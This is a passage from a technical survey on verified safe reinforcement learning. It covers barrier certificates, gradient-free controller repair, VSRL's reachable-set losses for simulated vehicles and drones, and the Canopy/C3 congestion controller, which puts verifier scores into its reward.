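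For example, in a version of the cart with an all-time guarantee, the certificate is an edge, no higher than 1, that a cart starting below it never passes. An edge at 1 works for pushes up to 0.5, as found earlier, and a lower edge allows only smaller pushes. If c loosens only this limit on the push, then c\* = θ − 0.5 for larger pushes. At a push of 0.8, the slack is 0.3 and its slope is 1, so the failed search still gives training the direction and size of the change needed, which is a decrease of 0.3 in the push.

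Squaring the slack has a drawback. With the cart's reward of −(θ − 1)², the best push for a given λ is

θ = 0.5 + 0.5/(1 + λ)

and the slack is 0.5/(1 + λ). It is 0.05 at λ = 9 and 0.005 at λ = 99, but never zero, because the penalty becomes flat just where the certificate begins to exist. A linear penalty would reach zero slack at λ = 1. Accordingly, the paper's theorem on reaching the best certified controller assumes that λ grows without limit and that every iteration finds an exact global maximum. When the reward favours controllers that already have certificates, training can reach zero much sooner. This may have helped in the stability experiments, where the reward was minus the distance to the target.

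Wang and colleagues tested four systems with two to six state variables, using polynomial controllers instead of neural networks. Their method found every certificate they looked for. The baseline was a reinforcement-learning method, with a constraint on distance from the unsafe region for the safety tasks. It found only one certificate, for the stability of a lane-keeping car. The largest system was a rotating body with six state variables and three control inputs, but its certificate was for stability, not safety. The largest system with a safety certificate was the lane-keeping car, which has four state variables.

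Each iteration took about 7 seconds on the six-variable system. Higher-degree certificates are more flexible, but the inner problem grows quickly with the degree. At degree 6 on that system, one formulation had 26,502 variables and ran out of time, while a linear programming alternative had 4,849 and finished. Kushwaha and Biron list heavy computation and sensitivity to calibration among the drawbacks of bilevel barrier methods generally.

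The method learns unknown physical constants from data while it trains the controller, and the certificate applies to the learned values. In the experiments, the learned values always approached the true ones, but this is not guaranteed. The paper reports certificates and sample trajectories but no returns, so how much certification reduces reward is unknown here too.

### Repair without a gradient

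Any gradient step changes the whole controller, including parts that were already safe. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by searching for changes directly. Its method, ReachECO, works on controllers that divide the state space into finitely many cells and take one fixed action in each. When a reachable set touches the unsafe region, ReachECO looks for other actions that would keep the system safe from that point. If there are none, it goes back a step and looks for an earlier change that leads to safety over more steps. This matters when, for example, a car one step away from an obstacle is already going too fast to stop in time.

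Fixes for different failures may require different actions in the same cell, so ReachECO has to find one set of actions that fixes every failure. The procedure always ends, and any controller it certifies is safe for the given model. If it tries every available action, it is also complete relative to the verifier's over-approximation, which none of the gradient methods guarantees. Kresse and colleagues repaired unsafe controllers on three benchmarks: cruise control, two-dimensional docking and a car moving in a plane.

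ReachECO has no Lagrange multiplier λ. It protects the original controller's performance by leaving every cell outside the repair unchanged. This keeps the edits local but does not guarantee that they reduce reward as little as possible.

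## Verified safe reinforcement learning for vehicles and drones

VSRL (verified safe reinforcement learning), which Wu and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, trains neural networks to steer simulated cars and drones. It aims both to maximise reward and to prove that the vehicles stay within a physical limit. During training, a verifier bounds where the vehicles could be at each step, and the longest proof covers 80 steps. By contrast, VEL and ReachECO stop optimising reward once the verifier is in use, and CAROL's proofs concern reward under false sensor readings.

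### One constraint tested, another proved

VSRL's problem has two safety constraints:

maximise J(θ) subject to

- E[Cᵢ] ≤ dᵢ for every cost i (tested on sampled runs)
- sₜ is safe for t = 1, …, K, from every starting state s₀ in S₀ (proved)

Here Cᵢ is a run's total discounted cost of type i, and S₀ is the starting set. The tested constraint covers the whole run, which lasts 500 steps in the experiments, but the proved one covers only the first K steps. Wu and colleagues set every limit dᵢ to zero, so the policy should never break a limit at any step.

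The verifier needs a formula for the environment, so VSRL assumes that a known ReLU network, F, gives the next state from the current state and action, with no randomness. The verifier can then chain copies of the policy and F into one deep network and bound its output with the differentiable methods in α,β-CROWN. Because the model is deterministic, a single simulated run shows whether one starting state is safe, but the verifier is needed to cover all the starting states between the simulated ones.

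The training loss is

L = L_SafeRL + λ · L_Bound

L_SafeRL is an ordinary safe reinforcement-learning loss, which covers the reward and the sampled costs. L_Bound is the verified loss.

### Measuring the overlap with an obstacle

For each piece of the starting set, the verifier returns a box that contains every state the system could be in after k steps. VSRL gives the box a region cost, C_R, which is zero if the box misses the unsafe states and positive if it overlaps them. For an obstacle that stretches from a to b along a line, and a box from l to u,

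C_R = max(u − a, 0) · max(b − l, 0)

If the obstacle is [1, 2] and the box is [0.6, 1.2], the cost is 0.2 × 1.4 = 0.28. One of the two factors becomes zero once the whole box is on one side of the obstacle.

The product form affects how training removes the overlap. The slope of the cost is 1.4 for the upper end of the box and −0.2 for the lower end, so gradient descent lowers the upper end quickly and raises the lower end slowly. The box gets narrower and also moves left, which is the shorter way out. Written with the box's centre c and radius r, the same cost is

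C_R = (r + 0.5)² − (c − 1.5)²

because the obstacle has a radius of 0.5 and its centre at 1.5. For the box above, this is 0.64 − 0.36. Shrinking the radius lowers the cost at a rate of 1.6, and moving the centre away lowers it at a rate of 1.2. Shrinking has the steeper slope whenever the two overlap.

A policy can shrink the box by steering neighbouring states closer together or by tightening the bound. On the cart, training with plain interval arithmetic didn't encourage the policy to use feedback, but training with CROWN bounds did. The safety loss has one weakness. When the box is centred exactly on the obstacle, the gradient shrinks the box but doesn't move it to either side.

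### A weight that rises as the overlap shrinks

VSRL sets the weight on the verified loss by a ratio:

λ = min(λ_max, a_r · L_SafeRL / L_Bound)

The constant a_r fixes the size of the verified term relative to the main loss, and λ_max is a cap. For example, take L_SafeRL = 10, a_r = 0.1 and λ_max = 10:

| L_Bound | λ | λ · L_Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.28 | 3.6 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
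| 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 |

Until λ reaches its cap, the verified term is a tenth of the main loss. Wu and colleagues say that this keeps training on the bound effective when L_Bound is small. It works only if the software treats λ as a constant when it computes the gradient. If the software differentiated λ too, the verified term would be a_r times the main loss, and the bound would not influence the policy. With λ held constant, each unit of overlap contributes 50 times as much to the gradient at L_Bound = 0.1 as at L_Bound = 5. Below 0.1, λ stays at its cap, so the verified term is a penalty with a fixed weight of 10.

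When the violation is large, dual ascent raises λ fastest, whereas VSRL's λ is at its lowest. VSRL's λ depends only on the current values of the two losses.

A weight without memory can't oscillate the way multipliers do when they lag behind the policy. VSRL also changes its constraint each time the horizon grows during training, so a multiplier built up for one horizon may be wrong for the next. If the verifier can never prove some region safe, the ratio keeps the verified term at a fixed share of the loss, whereas an uncapped multiplier would keep growing.

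However, λ no longer measures how much reward a looser limit would gain, and it depends on the level of L_SafeRL, which is arbitrary. In the cart example, let the main loss be (θ − 1)², let the verified loss be the excess of the push over 0.8, and let a_r be 0.1. If training starts at the push with the highest reward, θ = 1, the main loss is zero, so λ is also zero and the cart stays at a push that the verifier rejects. Adding 1 to the main loss doesn't change which push is best, but it raises λ to 0.1 × 1/0.2 = 0.5, and training then lowers the push to 0.8. Dual ascent would behave the same way with either version of the loss.

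In practice, a reinforcement-learning loss rarely reaches exactly zero, but its value depends on factors such as the scale of the rewards. In common algorithms the loss can also be negative, and a negative λ would reward the policy for overlapping obstacles. Wu and colleagues say they base λ on the "magnitude" of the losses, which presumably means they ignore the sign.

Near the limit, λ equals its cap, λ_max, and training leaves some overlap if that cap is below the optimal multiplier. The paper reports no values for λ_max or a_r and doesn't compare the rule with dual ascent or a fixed weight, so the rule's contribution to the results is unknown.

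### Proving one step, then the next

Bounds over 50 steps of an ordinary policy are too loose to guide training well. VSRL therefore uses a curriculum, which trains on easier versions of the task first. It starts from a policy that has already learned the task by ordinary safe reinforcement learning, and divides the starting set into a grid of cells. In phase 1, the verifier bounds one step from every cell, and VSRL trains on the cells whose boxes overlap an obstacle. Phase 2 does the same for the second step, and so on up to step K. A phase ends when no box overlaps an obstacle or after a fixed number of attempts.

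Wu and colleagues argue that a policy already proved for the earlier steps fits the model closely, which keeps the next step's bounds tight. VSRL also computes how quickly C_R falls as each side of a starting cell shrinks, and splits the side where it falls fastest. For the drones, it gives priority to position and angle because the limits mostly concern those. If a cell fails, the verifier can split it further, down to a minimum size of 0.00625 for the three-dimensional drone. Splitting only the three position axes that finely everywhere would give about 164,000 cells, and the drone has nine other state variables.

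A proof for K steps needs every earlier step to be safe too. A drone that is clear of everything at step 20 may have passed close to a different obstacle at step 8, and changing the weights to fix step 20 can push it into that obstacle. At the end of each phase, VSRL therefore stores the cells whose boxes came within a small distance of the unsafe states, together with the step at which this happened. L_Bound adds the region costs of these stored cells to those of the cells that currently fail:

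L_Bound = C_R(failing cells at step k) + sum of C_R(stored cells at their own steps)

Each stored step needs its own chain of network copies. To save memory, VSRL merges neighbouring steps into groups.

### Verifying in segments

The chain for step k contains k copies of the policy and the model, and computing a gradient through all of them can exceed a graphics card's memory. VSRL splits the horizon into segments. The verifier bounds the first segment, uses the resulting box as the starting set for the next, and continues to step k. Only the last segment contributes a gradient, so memory use depends on the length of a segment rather than the whole horizon.

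Using segments saves a lot of training time on longer horizons. On the lane-following task with a 20-step horizon, 20 training epochs on a single cell took 24.8 seconds with segments and 185.5 seconds without. On the three-dimensional drone task with an eight-step horizon, the times were 49.9 seconds with segments and 403.6 seconds without. At five steps, the two versions took about equally long on every task.

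Restarting from a box loosens the bounds, though Wu and colleagues argue that the earlier bounds tend to be tight because training has already optimized them. A gradient limited to the last segment also treats that segment's starting box as fixed. If a drone has to brake at step 10 to miss an obstacle at step 20, a gradient through steps 16 to 20 doesn't account for the effect of the earlier braking. The drone may still learn to brake earlier, because the same weights determine the action at every step, but this isn't guaranteed.

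Longer segments reduce this problem. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* describes the basic procedure, which advances one step at a time and produces a sequence of sets called a forward reachable tube. VSRL advances several steps at once during training. According to Wu and colleagues, this is faster and helps training avoid dead ends, in which the policy proved safe for step k leaves the vehicle next to an obstacle and moving towards it.

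### A set of controllers

Training can finish with parts of the starting set unproved. A phase may run out of attempts, and later phases may undo what earlier ones achieved, because the stored cells only add to a loss and aren't hard constraints. A capped λ may also be too small to enforce safety. The public code from Wu and colleagues labels a saved controller "not verified" if any cell fails.

VSRL deals with the remaining cells by training more controllers:

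1. The verifier checks the trained policy over all K steps from every cell. VSRL records the proved cells in a table, along with the policy's weights.
2. It sorts the unproved cells by the kind of violation. With two obstacles there can be three groups, for cells that might hit the first, the second or both.
3. It fine-tunes a copy of the policy for each group and verifies the copy on that group.
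4. It adds the newly proved cells to the table and repeats the process with whatever is left.

When a run begins, the system looks up the starting state and uses the matching controller. If every cell has an entry, the proof covers the whole starting set. The loop may never end, because some cells may have no controller that can be verified.

Using two controllers can also increase reward, as in the cart example. Interval arithmetic can prove that a push of 0.9 is safe from the lower half of the starting set and 0.85 from the upper half. A single controller has to use 0.85 everywhere, but a pair can use 0.9 from the lower half.

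The table gives the share of the starting set that could be verified as safe at the final horizon with a single controller. Verifying the whole starting set required one controller for lane following, two for vehicle avoidance, four for the two-dimensional drone with fixed obstacles, and two for the same drone with moving obstacles.

| Task | Proved with one controller |
|---|---|
| Vehicle avoidance | 99.0% |
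| 2D drone, fixed obstacles | 97.6% |
| 2D drone, moving obstacles | 96.9% |
| 3D drone | 74.7% |

### Proved horizons and rewards

Wu and colleagues compared VSRL with six other methods, none of which trains on a verifier's bound. PPO-Lag uses an ordinary Lagrange multiplier on sampled cost, and PPO-PID uses the PID version. CAP and MBPPO learn with a model of the environment, CBF-RL uses barrier functions, and RESPO estimates the states from which the system can stay safe. The horizons below are the largest number of steps for which the verifier could prove the whole starting set safe, and the rewards are averages over ten full runs, with standard deviations.

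| Task | VSRL horizon | Best other horizon | VSRL reward | Best other reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 80 | 8 | 214 ± 5 | 383 ± 7 (RESPO) |
| Vehicle avoidance | 50 | 13 | 401 ± 4 | 393 ± 35 (CAP) |
| 2D drone, fixed obstacles | 50 | 14 | 401 ± 20 | 411 ± 25 (PPO-PID) |
| 2D drone, moving obstacles | 50 | 8 | 364 ± 4 | 374 ± 6 (MBPPO) |
| 3D drone | 15 | 4 | 122 ± 14 | 145 ± 12 (PPO-PID) |

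Among the other methods, the one with the longest horizon often doesn't have the highest reward. For example, RESPO has a 14-step proof for the 2D drone with fixed obstacles, but a reward of only 339.

VSRL's horizons are about four to ten times as long as those of the best alternative. Wu and colleagues also ran tests from ten million sampled starting states per task, for up to 500 steps each, and VSRL was the only method with no safety violations.

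The VSRL paper reports that reward fell significantly only on lane following. That is a fair description of the two-dimensional drone results, where VSRL's reward is 2% to 3% below the best of the others. On the three-dimensional drone, though, its reward is 16% below PPO-PID's and lower than five of the six methods'. PPO-PID broke a limit from nearly 12% of the starting states there, so some of its extra reward may come from flying routes that a safe drone can't use.

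VSRL's most favourable result is on vehicle avoidance, where a car has to reach a destination among five moving squares while keeping within limits on speed and angle. VSRL earned as much reward as CAP, the best of the other methods, but CAP violated a limit from more than 10% of starting states. As with MBPO on the Ant robot, the other methods must have earned less than was possible. Unlike them, VSRL also had the advantages of a second controller and further training on top of an already trained policy.

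### Safe in tests, unproved by the verifier

The two methods that apply Lagrange multipliers to sampled cost show how far tested safety can differ from proved safety. The table gives the share of the starting set that was safe in tests and the share that the verifier could prove safe, both over the same number of steps.

| Task (steps) | PPO-Lag, tested | PPO-Lag, proved | PPO-PID, tested | PPO-PID, proved |
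|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following (80) | 99.9% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 88.5% |
| Vehicle avoidance (50) | 87.8% | 72.8% | 89.4% | 72.0% |
| 2D drone, fixed obstacles (50) | 83.4% | 0% | 99.3% | 0% |
| 2D drone, moving obstacles (50) | 99.7% | 0% | 99.7% | 0% |
| 3D drone (15) | 85.2% | 0% | 89.4% | 0% |

With moving obstacles, only about 0.3% of the drone's sampled starts led to a violation under either method, yet the verifier couldn't prove any cell safe. A few cells can't be proved safe because they contain unsafe states. Most of the others probably fail because the verifier's bounds are too loose, since ordinary training doesn't encourage policies with tight bounds.

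Better control of the multiplier didn't fix this. With fixed obstacles, the PID rule raised the share found safe in testing from 83.4% to 99.3%, but the share proved safe stayed at zero. On lane following, the share found safe in testing was the same with and without PID, while the share proved safe was ten percentage points lower with PID. The multiplier is adjusted according to the violation it is given, which here came from sampled costs.

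Training on the bound seems to account for most of VSRL's advantage. Even with a single controller, VSRL proved 96.9% of the starting set safe for the drone with moving obstacles, while the best of the other methods proved 57.1%. For the three-dimensional drone, the figures were 74.7% and 41.1%. However, Wu and colleagues tested VSRL only without the segments and without the extra controllers, so it's unclear how much the curriculum and the stored cells each helped.

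### The price of the last 0.2%

In lane following, a car has to hold a target speed and stay in the middle of its lane. RESPO earned a reward of 383 and was safe in at least 99.9% of tests. VSRL was safe in all of them but earned 214, or 44% less.

The verified horizons, 80 steps for VSRL and 7 for RESPO, exaggerate the difference in safety. A horizon counts only if the proof covers the entire starting set, so a few bad cells can shorten it greatly. The verifier proved RESPO's controller safe for all 80 steps from 99.8% of the starting set. By that measure, VSRL gave up reward to cover the remaining 0.2%, and to gain the last tenth of a percent or less of safety in the tests.

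VSRL might keep more reward by using its table of controllers to combine the two methods. It could use RESPO's controller from the starting cells where the verifier accepts it, and its own from the other 0.2%. This mixture would have the same 80-step proof. If reward varies little between starting states, the average reward would be 0.998 × 383 + 0.002 × 214, or just under 383. After step 80, the mixture might have a few violations that VSRL's controller avoids. Wu and colleagues used one controller for this task and did not try such a mixture, so the proof may not require the large loss of reward.

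The paper doesn't explain why reward fell so much. The car receives e^(−d) per step, where d is its distance from the ideal combination of position, angle and speed, so a perfect 500-step run would earn 500. A reward of 214 corresponds to a constant distance of about 0.85, and 383 to about 0.27. Driving too slowly is a plausible cause, because a slow car covers less ground per step and its reachable sets stay small.

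The designer also influences the trade-off directly, by watching the reward and deciding how many more steps of proof are worth having. Wu and colleagues' code comes with instructions to stop training on reaching the target horizon or noticing a significant drop in reward. The formula for λ therefore doesn't determine by itself how much reward to give up. The paper reports rewards only for the final controllers, so a reader can't tell how much reward would have been lost for a 40-step proof.

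### Small models and short horizons

The proofs apply to very small neural models of the vehicles, each with two hidden layers. Each layer has 8 units for lane following, 10 for vehicle avoidance, 6 for the two-dimensional drone and 16 for the three-dimensional one. The models approximate standard equations of motion, but VSRL adds no margin for model error, whereas CAROL adds one to its boxes. An error of 0.001 in position at each step, always in the same direction, would add up to 0.05 after 50 steps, which is half the width of one of the moving obstacles. The test runs appear to use the same neural models. If so, the perfect test record also applies to the models and is weak evidence of safety under the original equations or on a real drone.

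The models also leave out wind and sensor noise, and the proofs assume that the obstacles move exactly as planned. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) addresses the harder problem of environments with unknown dynamics.

The horizons are short in real time. A step of the drone models lasts 0.02 seconds, so the proof covers the first second of a ten-second flight in two dimensions and the first 0.3 seconds, or 15 of 500 steps, in three. Staying safe for even 0.3 seconds requires active control, because the ground is only 0.05 below the lowest starting position and a drone without power would hit it in about five steps.

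Wu and colleagues say a key limitation of their method is that a finite horizon gives "clearly weaker safety guarantees" than forward invariance. A drone that flies to a goal doesn't return to its starting set, so a permanent guarantee would need a second proof for a region around the goal, like the one VEL found for the oscillator.

They reply that a finite horizon is more pragmatic, because invariance has proved extremely difficult for anything beyond the simplest dynamics, while VSRL's policies were in practice safe for whole runs. The tests support this last claim. With no failures in ten million random starts, the true failure rate is below about three in ten million, at 95% confidence, for starts drawn in the same way from the same model. This is strong evidence of safety after step K, but it is the same kind of evidence that ordinary safe reinforcement learning relies on.

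## Canopy: verifier feedback in the reward of a network congestion controller

VSRL needs a formula for how its vehicles move, and CAROL learns one. Nobody has a reliable formula for the internet, where the delay on a link depends on what many other senders are doing. Canopy, a system for training network controllers, doesn't need one because it proves narrower properties, each about a single decision. It also includes the verifier's result in the reward, so an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can use it. Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024) first released Canopy in December 2024 as *C3*, and the design and figures below come from that version.

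### Rescaling the window

A congestion window limits how much unacknowledged data a computer can have in flight over a network. A window that is too small leaves part of the link idle, but if it is too large, packets queue in a buffer, which adds delay, and the buffer eventually overflows. Cubic, a widely used rule for setting the window in the internet protocol TCP, treats lost packets as the sign of congestion, while an alternative called Vegas uses delay.

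Orca, the controller that C3 builds on, adds a learned agent to Cubic. Cubic adjusts the window with every acknowledgement. At longer intervals the agent looks at recent throughput, losses, queueing delay and a few other measurements, and outputs a number a between −1 and 1:

window = 2^(2a) × Cubic's window

When a = 0, the agent leaves Cubic's suggestion unchanged. At the extremes of a, it cuts the suggestion to a quarter or quadruples it. Orca's reward is roughly throughput minus a penalty for lost packets, all divided by delay.

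Orca was trained on many network conditions, but Yang and colleagues found two kinds of failure under conditions that the training had evidently not covered. In one test, they added random errors of up to 5% to the delay that Orca observed. Orca then kept a small window even when the noisy readings showed low delay, leaving much of the link unused. In another test, without noise, Cubic suggested a window above 100 packets while Orca kept cutting it to below 50, which requires an a below −0.5. This kept the sending rate low for a long time.

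Independent tests gave similar results. Mazilu, Giacomoni and Parisis (2025), in *Learning-Based vs Human-Derived Congestion Control*, changed a link's bandwidth and its base delay (the round-trip time with no queue) every ten seconds. Orca's sending rate collapsed after one large rise in base delay, and it did not respond when bandwidth rose ten seconds later. Plain Cubic did best in this test.

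### From a rule to a score

A property in C3 pairs a range of inputs with a range of allowed outputs. The performance property requires that the window not grow if the queueing delay has been high for the last few steps (0.75 to 1 on a normalised scale), and not shrink if the delay has been low (0 to 0.25). A separate robustness property requires that the window change by at most 1% when the observed state has an error of up to 5%.

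At each training step, C3 replaces the delays in the agent's current measurements with the whole high range, then with the whole low range, and leaves the other measurements unchanged. Interval bound propagation then gives a range for a, and from that a range for the change in the window. The agent thus gets feedback about delays it has not encountered in training. However, some of these inputs may be impossible. For example, round-trip time includes queueing delay, so a short measured round trip may not be compatible with a long queue.

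Suppose the delay is high, the last window was 100 packets, and Cubic suggests 100 again. The window will not grow if a is at most 0. If the bound on a is [−0.3, 0.2], the overshoot is 0.2, which would allow a window of 2^0.4 = 1.32 times Cubic's. The window can then be between 66 and 132 packets, a change of −34 to +32. C3's score is the share of this range in which the window does not grow, 34/66, or 0.52. The score is 1 if the whole range satisfies the rule and 0 if none of it does. For the performance property, C3 averages the scores for high and low delay.

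The limit on a also depends on the window Cubic suggests. If Cubic suggests 120 packets after a window of 100, a must be about −0.13 or lower to keep the window from growing.

A graded score is easier to learn from than a pass or fail, but Canopy's does not measure how far the bound exceeds the limit. In the example, a bound of [0.01, 0.02] on a would let the window grow by at most 3% but scores 0, while [−0.3, 0.2] allows growth of up to 32% and scores 0.52. A looser bound can also score higher. Lowering the −0.3 to −0.8 raises the score to 0.68, although the worst case is unchanged. VSRL's region cost, by contrast, rises when the box widens. Subtracting the overshoot from the reward would avoid both problems.

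Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues had already added a graded measure of safety violations to a navigating robot's reward in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023). Their measure is the share of inputs around a dangerous state for which the policy picks a forbidden action, such as driving forward with an obstacle just ahead. Computing this share by formal verification took about 157 seconds on average, which was too slow for training, so they estimated it from sampled inputs. With 100 samples, the estimate took 0.05 seconds and was off by 0.69%.

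In an arena it had not seen in training, the robot averaged 7.7 successes with the graded penalty, at a collision cost of 17.9. It averaged 6.4 successes with an ordinary penalty for each collision, at a collision cost of 25.5, and 2.5 with a Lagrangian method, at a collision cost of 18.2. These results favour graded feedback, but the sampled estimate is not a proof, so Marchesini and colleagues had to run a formal verifier on the finished policies. C3's interval bounds are sound and fast enough to compute at every step, but they are loose.

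### A constraint turned into a fixed weight

C3 starts from a constrained problem:

maximise E[R] subject to C = C_max

R is Orca's own reward over a run, and C is the expected discounted sum of the verifier's scores. C_max is the value of C when every score is 1. No score can exceed 1, so C reaches C_max only if the verifier proves the property at every step the agent encounters. Averaging therefore does not weaken the constraint, as with DSE's limit of zero.

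The Lagrangian is E[R] + λ̂(C − C_max), where λ̂ is the multiplier. Solving it properly would require mixtures of controllers and repeated updates of λ̂. Yang and colleagues skip both steps. They drop the constant C_max and choose a fixed weight λ between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem:

maximise E[(1 − λ)R + λR_verifier]

R_verifier is the discounted sum of verifier scores in one run. Dividing the combined reward by 1 − λ shows that the weight λ corresponds to a multiplier of λ/(1 − λ). At the chosen value, λ = 0.25, a unit of verifier score counts a third as much as a unit of Orca's reward.

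The weight is fixed. Dual ascent would not have worked well on this constraint because C can never exceed C_max, so the multiplier could only rise, as with a clipped loss. A lower target, such as an average score of 0.8, would let the multiplier settle but would also allow some unproved decisions.

The sensitivity test compares three weights:

| λ | Equivalent multiplier | Delay | Link utilisation |
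|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.33 | baseline | baseline |
| 0.5 | 1 | 32% lower | 8.2% lower |
| 0.75 | 3 | 42% lower | 10.1% lower |

Most of the change comes from the first increase. Utilisation and delay both change, so the choice of λ = 0.25 depends on how much utilisation the designer will give up for lower delay. A designer with other priorities could reasonably choose 0.5.

The verifier's precision has a similar effect. In the main version, C3 cuts the delay range into five slices and bounds each separately. With a single slice, the bounds are looser and the 95th-percentile delay is 1.88 times as high. Ten slices lower delay by 27% but reduce utilisation. A designer who changes the number of slices may therefore need to choose λ again.

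Adding slices also slows training, because the performance property needs two verifier calls per slice. Orca trains at 29.6 epochs per second (an epoch here is a very short unit of training), while C3 trains at 6.2 with five slices and 3.4 with ten.

### Reward or gradient

Interval bounds are differentiable, so C3 could have used them in a verified loss. Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had done this in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, which introduced the RADIAL-PPO method compared with CAROL above. Their loss is a weighted sum of the usual loss and one computed from interval bounds. The weight is fixed, much like C3's, but in C3 the verifier's feedback reaches the policy through the reward instead of the loss.

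An agent might follow the rule a = 1.7 − 2d, where d is the delay. As d rises through the high range, from 0.75 to 1, a falls from 0.2 to −0.3, as in the earlier example. Gradient descent on the overshoot would lower the constant directly, as on the cart, from 1.7 to 1.5, and at 1.5 the property is proved.

C3 trains instead with TD3, the algorithm that Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) presented in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*. In TD3, rewards reach the policy only through a critic, a second network that estimates the future reward Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. The policy's weights θ then follow

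E[ ∂Q/∂a · ∂π/∂θ ]

where π is the policy. So the verifier's score has to show up in the critic as something that depends on the action.

But the immediate score does not depend on the action taken. If the delay at this step is 0.9, the agent's output is −0.1. If it tries −0.15 to explore, the score is still 0.52, because the verifier bounds the agent's whole rule and does not use the exploratory action. The critic can learn how actions relate to the score only indirectly. An action changes later states, some of which have better scores, and successive versions of the agent take different actions and get different scores. TD3 also learns from stored experience, and each stored score applies to the agent at the time it was stored, unless the software recomputes it.

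The indirect signal seems to work. When Yang and colleagues trained plain Orca and tracked its verifier score without using it in training, the score fell as Orca's own reward rose. When they included the score in the reward, it ended up higher, and Orca's own reward was only slightly lower. They did not compare this with training on a differentiated bound, which would probably teach the controller the property faster.

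Putting the verifier's feedback in the reward works even when the verifier has no gradient. It also gives the agent credit for actions that lead to states where its later decisions are easier to verify, which a loss on the current bound does not account for.

### Certified decisions and network performance

The evaluation used 18 synthetic bandwidth patterns and four recorded on commercial mobile networks. At every step, the verifier divided the delay range into 50 parts and checked each one. The ranges reported below cover both kinds of pattern and two buffer sizes.

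| Rule | Slices proved, Orca | Slices proved, C3 | Steps with all 50 slices proved, C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High delay: window must not grow | 24–44% | 54–69% | 50–66% |
| Low delay: window must not shrink | 14–43% | 67–75% | 62–71% |

The values in the last two columns are close, so most of the slices that passed belong to steps where all 50 passed. Only a small share of slices passed at the remaining steps. Whether a proof succeeds therefore seems to depend mainly on the other measurements and Cubic's suggestion, and much less on where the delay falls in the range.

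The property requires both rules to hold, but these figures are for each rule separately. If 50% of steps pass the first and 62% pass the second, the share that pass both could be from 12% to 50%. Some of the unproved decisions may also be harmless, since the interval bounds are loose.

A second C3 model, trained on the robustness property, had 44% to 70% of its steps fully proved, compared with under 5% for Orca. In tests with random errors of up to 5% in the observed delay, Orca lost as much as 18% of its utilisation, while the C3 model lost at most 2%. Neither C3 model was trained on both properties, so there is no evidence yet that one controller can have both benefits.

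The model trained on the performance property produced much shorter queues than Orca or Cubic. Buffer sizes here are multiples of the bandwidth-delay product, the amount of data the link can carry in one round trip.

| Reduction in 95th-percentile delay | Small buffer (1×) | Large buffer (5×) |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with Orca | 7–38% | 29–78% |
| Compared with Cubic | 13–47% | 57–84% |

With small buffers, C3's utilisation was 0.1% higher than Orca's on the synthetic patterns and 5% higher on the recorded ones, and it lost 18% and 30% fewer packets, respectively. Orca had trained only with buffers of 2×, and the rule against growing the window at high delay probably helped C3 because smaller buffers overflow sooner. With large buffers and recorded mobile bandwidth, C3's utilisation was 7.5% lower than Orca's. There, C3 waits for a long queue to drain before it raises the window. C3's utilisation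 was 2 to 7 percentage points higher than that of Vegas, which also keeps queues short.

### What a proof about one decision leaves open

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) calls this kind of proof step-wise, meaning that it covers whether the policy can choose an unsafe action in a given situation but not what happens afterward. Such a proof therefore takes little compute and needs no environment model. C3's proofs are narrower still. Each one covers a range of delays but only the throughput, losses and other measurements observed at that step, so a new combination of measurements needs a new proof.

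A controller could perform badly even if every decision were proved to obey the rules. A sender that never changed its window would always obey both performance rules. If filling the link takes a window of 100 packets and the sender stays at 50, half the link's capacity goes unused. C3 was meant to prevent this lasting under-use, but only Orca's own reward discourages it.

The rules can also be wrong when the route changes. According to Mazilu and colleagues, Orca and similar controllers rely on the lowest round-trip time they have seen. If traffic moves to a longer route, the extra travel time can look like queuing delay. The high-delay rule would then forbid a larger window even though the longer route requires one. C3's test patterns vary the bandwidth, so they do not show how often this would happen.

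Other problems appear only when several senders share a network. In the tests by Mazilu and colleagues, when two Orca senders shared a link with a 1× buffer, one consistently got more than twice as much bandwidth as the other. The C3 evaluation used one sender at a time and did not measure fairness.

*Contracts* (2025) shows how a reasonable rule for one sender can fail in a larger network. Suppose every sender raises its rate when delay is below a fixed threshold and cuts it when delay is above. Local traffic on each of two consecutive links keeps that link's delay between half the threshold and the full threshold. A sender whose data crosses both links measures the sum of the two delays, which is always at or above the threshold. It therefore keeps cutting its rate until it has almost no bandwidth, even though each decision follows the rule. C3 normalises delay, which may change where the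 threshold falls for each sender, but a proof about single decisions cannot rule out such starvation.

Yang and colleagues say that properties of sequences would need a model of the network, which generally requires strong assumptions. Some useful properties need weaker assumptions. In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) proved for infinite runs that Aurora, another learned congestion controller, eventually raises its rate if network conditions stay excellent and eventually lowers it if they stay poor.

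Their method, k-induction, looks for k consecutive steps, from any starting point, in which the controller never makes the desired change. If no such sequence exists, the change must happen at least once in every k steps. The proof allows any network measurements that fit the stated conditions, provided that consecutive inputs agree on the history they share. The proof for excellent conditions needed k = 2 and took seconds. The proof for poor conditions needed k = 5 and took about four and a half hours, for a neural network with a single hidden layer of 48 units. C3's agent is larger, with two layers of 256 units.

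Aurora fails the corresponding rule for single decisions because it sometimes lowers its rate when conditions are excellent. The fixed-window sender has the opposite result, passing C3's rules at every step but failing the requirement to eventually raise its rate.

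## Reachable sets as training losses in robot control

Canopy's proofs cover one decision at a time because nobody has a reliable model of the internet. Robots are easier to model, so a verifier can compute reachable sets over many steps, and training can shape those sets. VSRL does this while maximising reward. Three systems from 2025 and 2026 do it mostly without a reward. Their networks learn from the position of a goal, the actions of an existing controller or recordings of a robot's motion. None of them updates a Lagrange multiplier.

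### Moving and shrinking boxes

*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* describes a method that trains a policy from its reachable sets alone. At every training iteration, CROWN computes a box of possible states for each step up to the horizon, starting each step from the previous box. The loss is a weighted sum of four kinds of measurement, each added up over the steps:

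- the distance from the centre of the box to the goal
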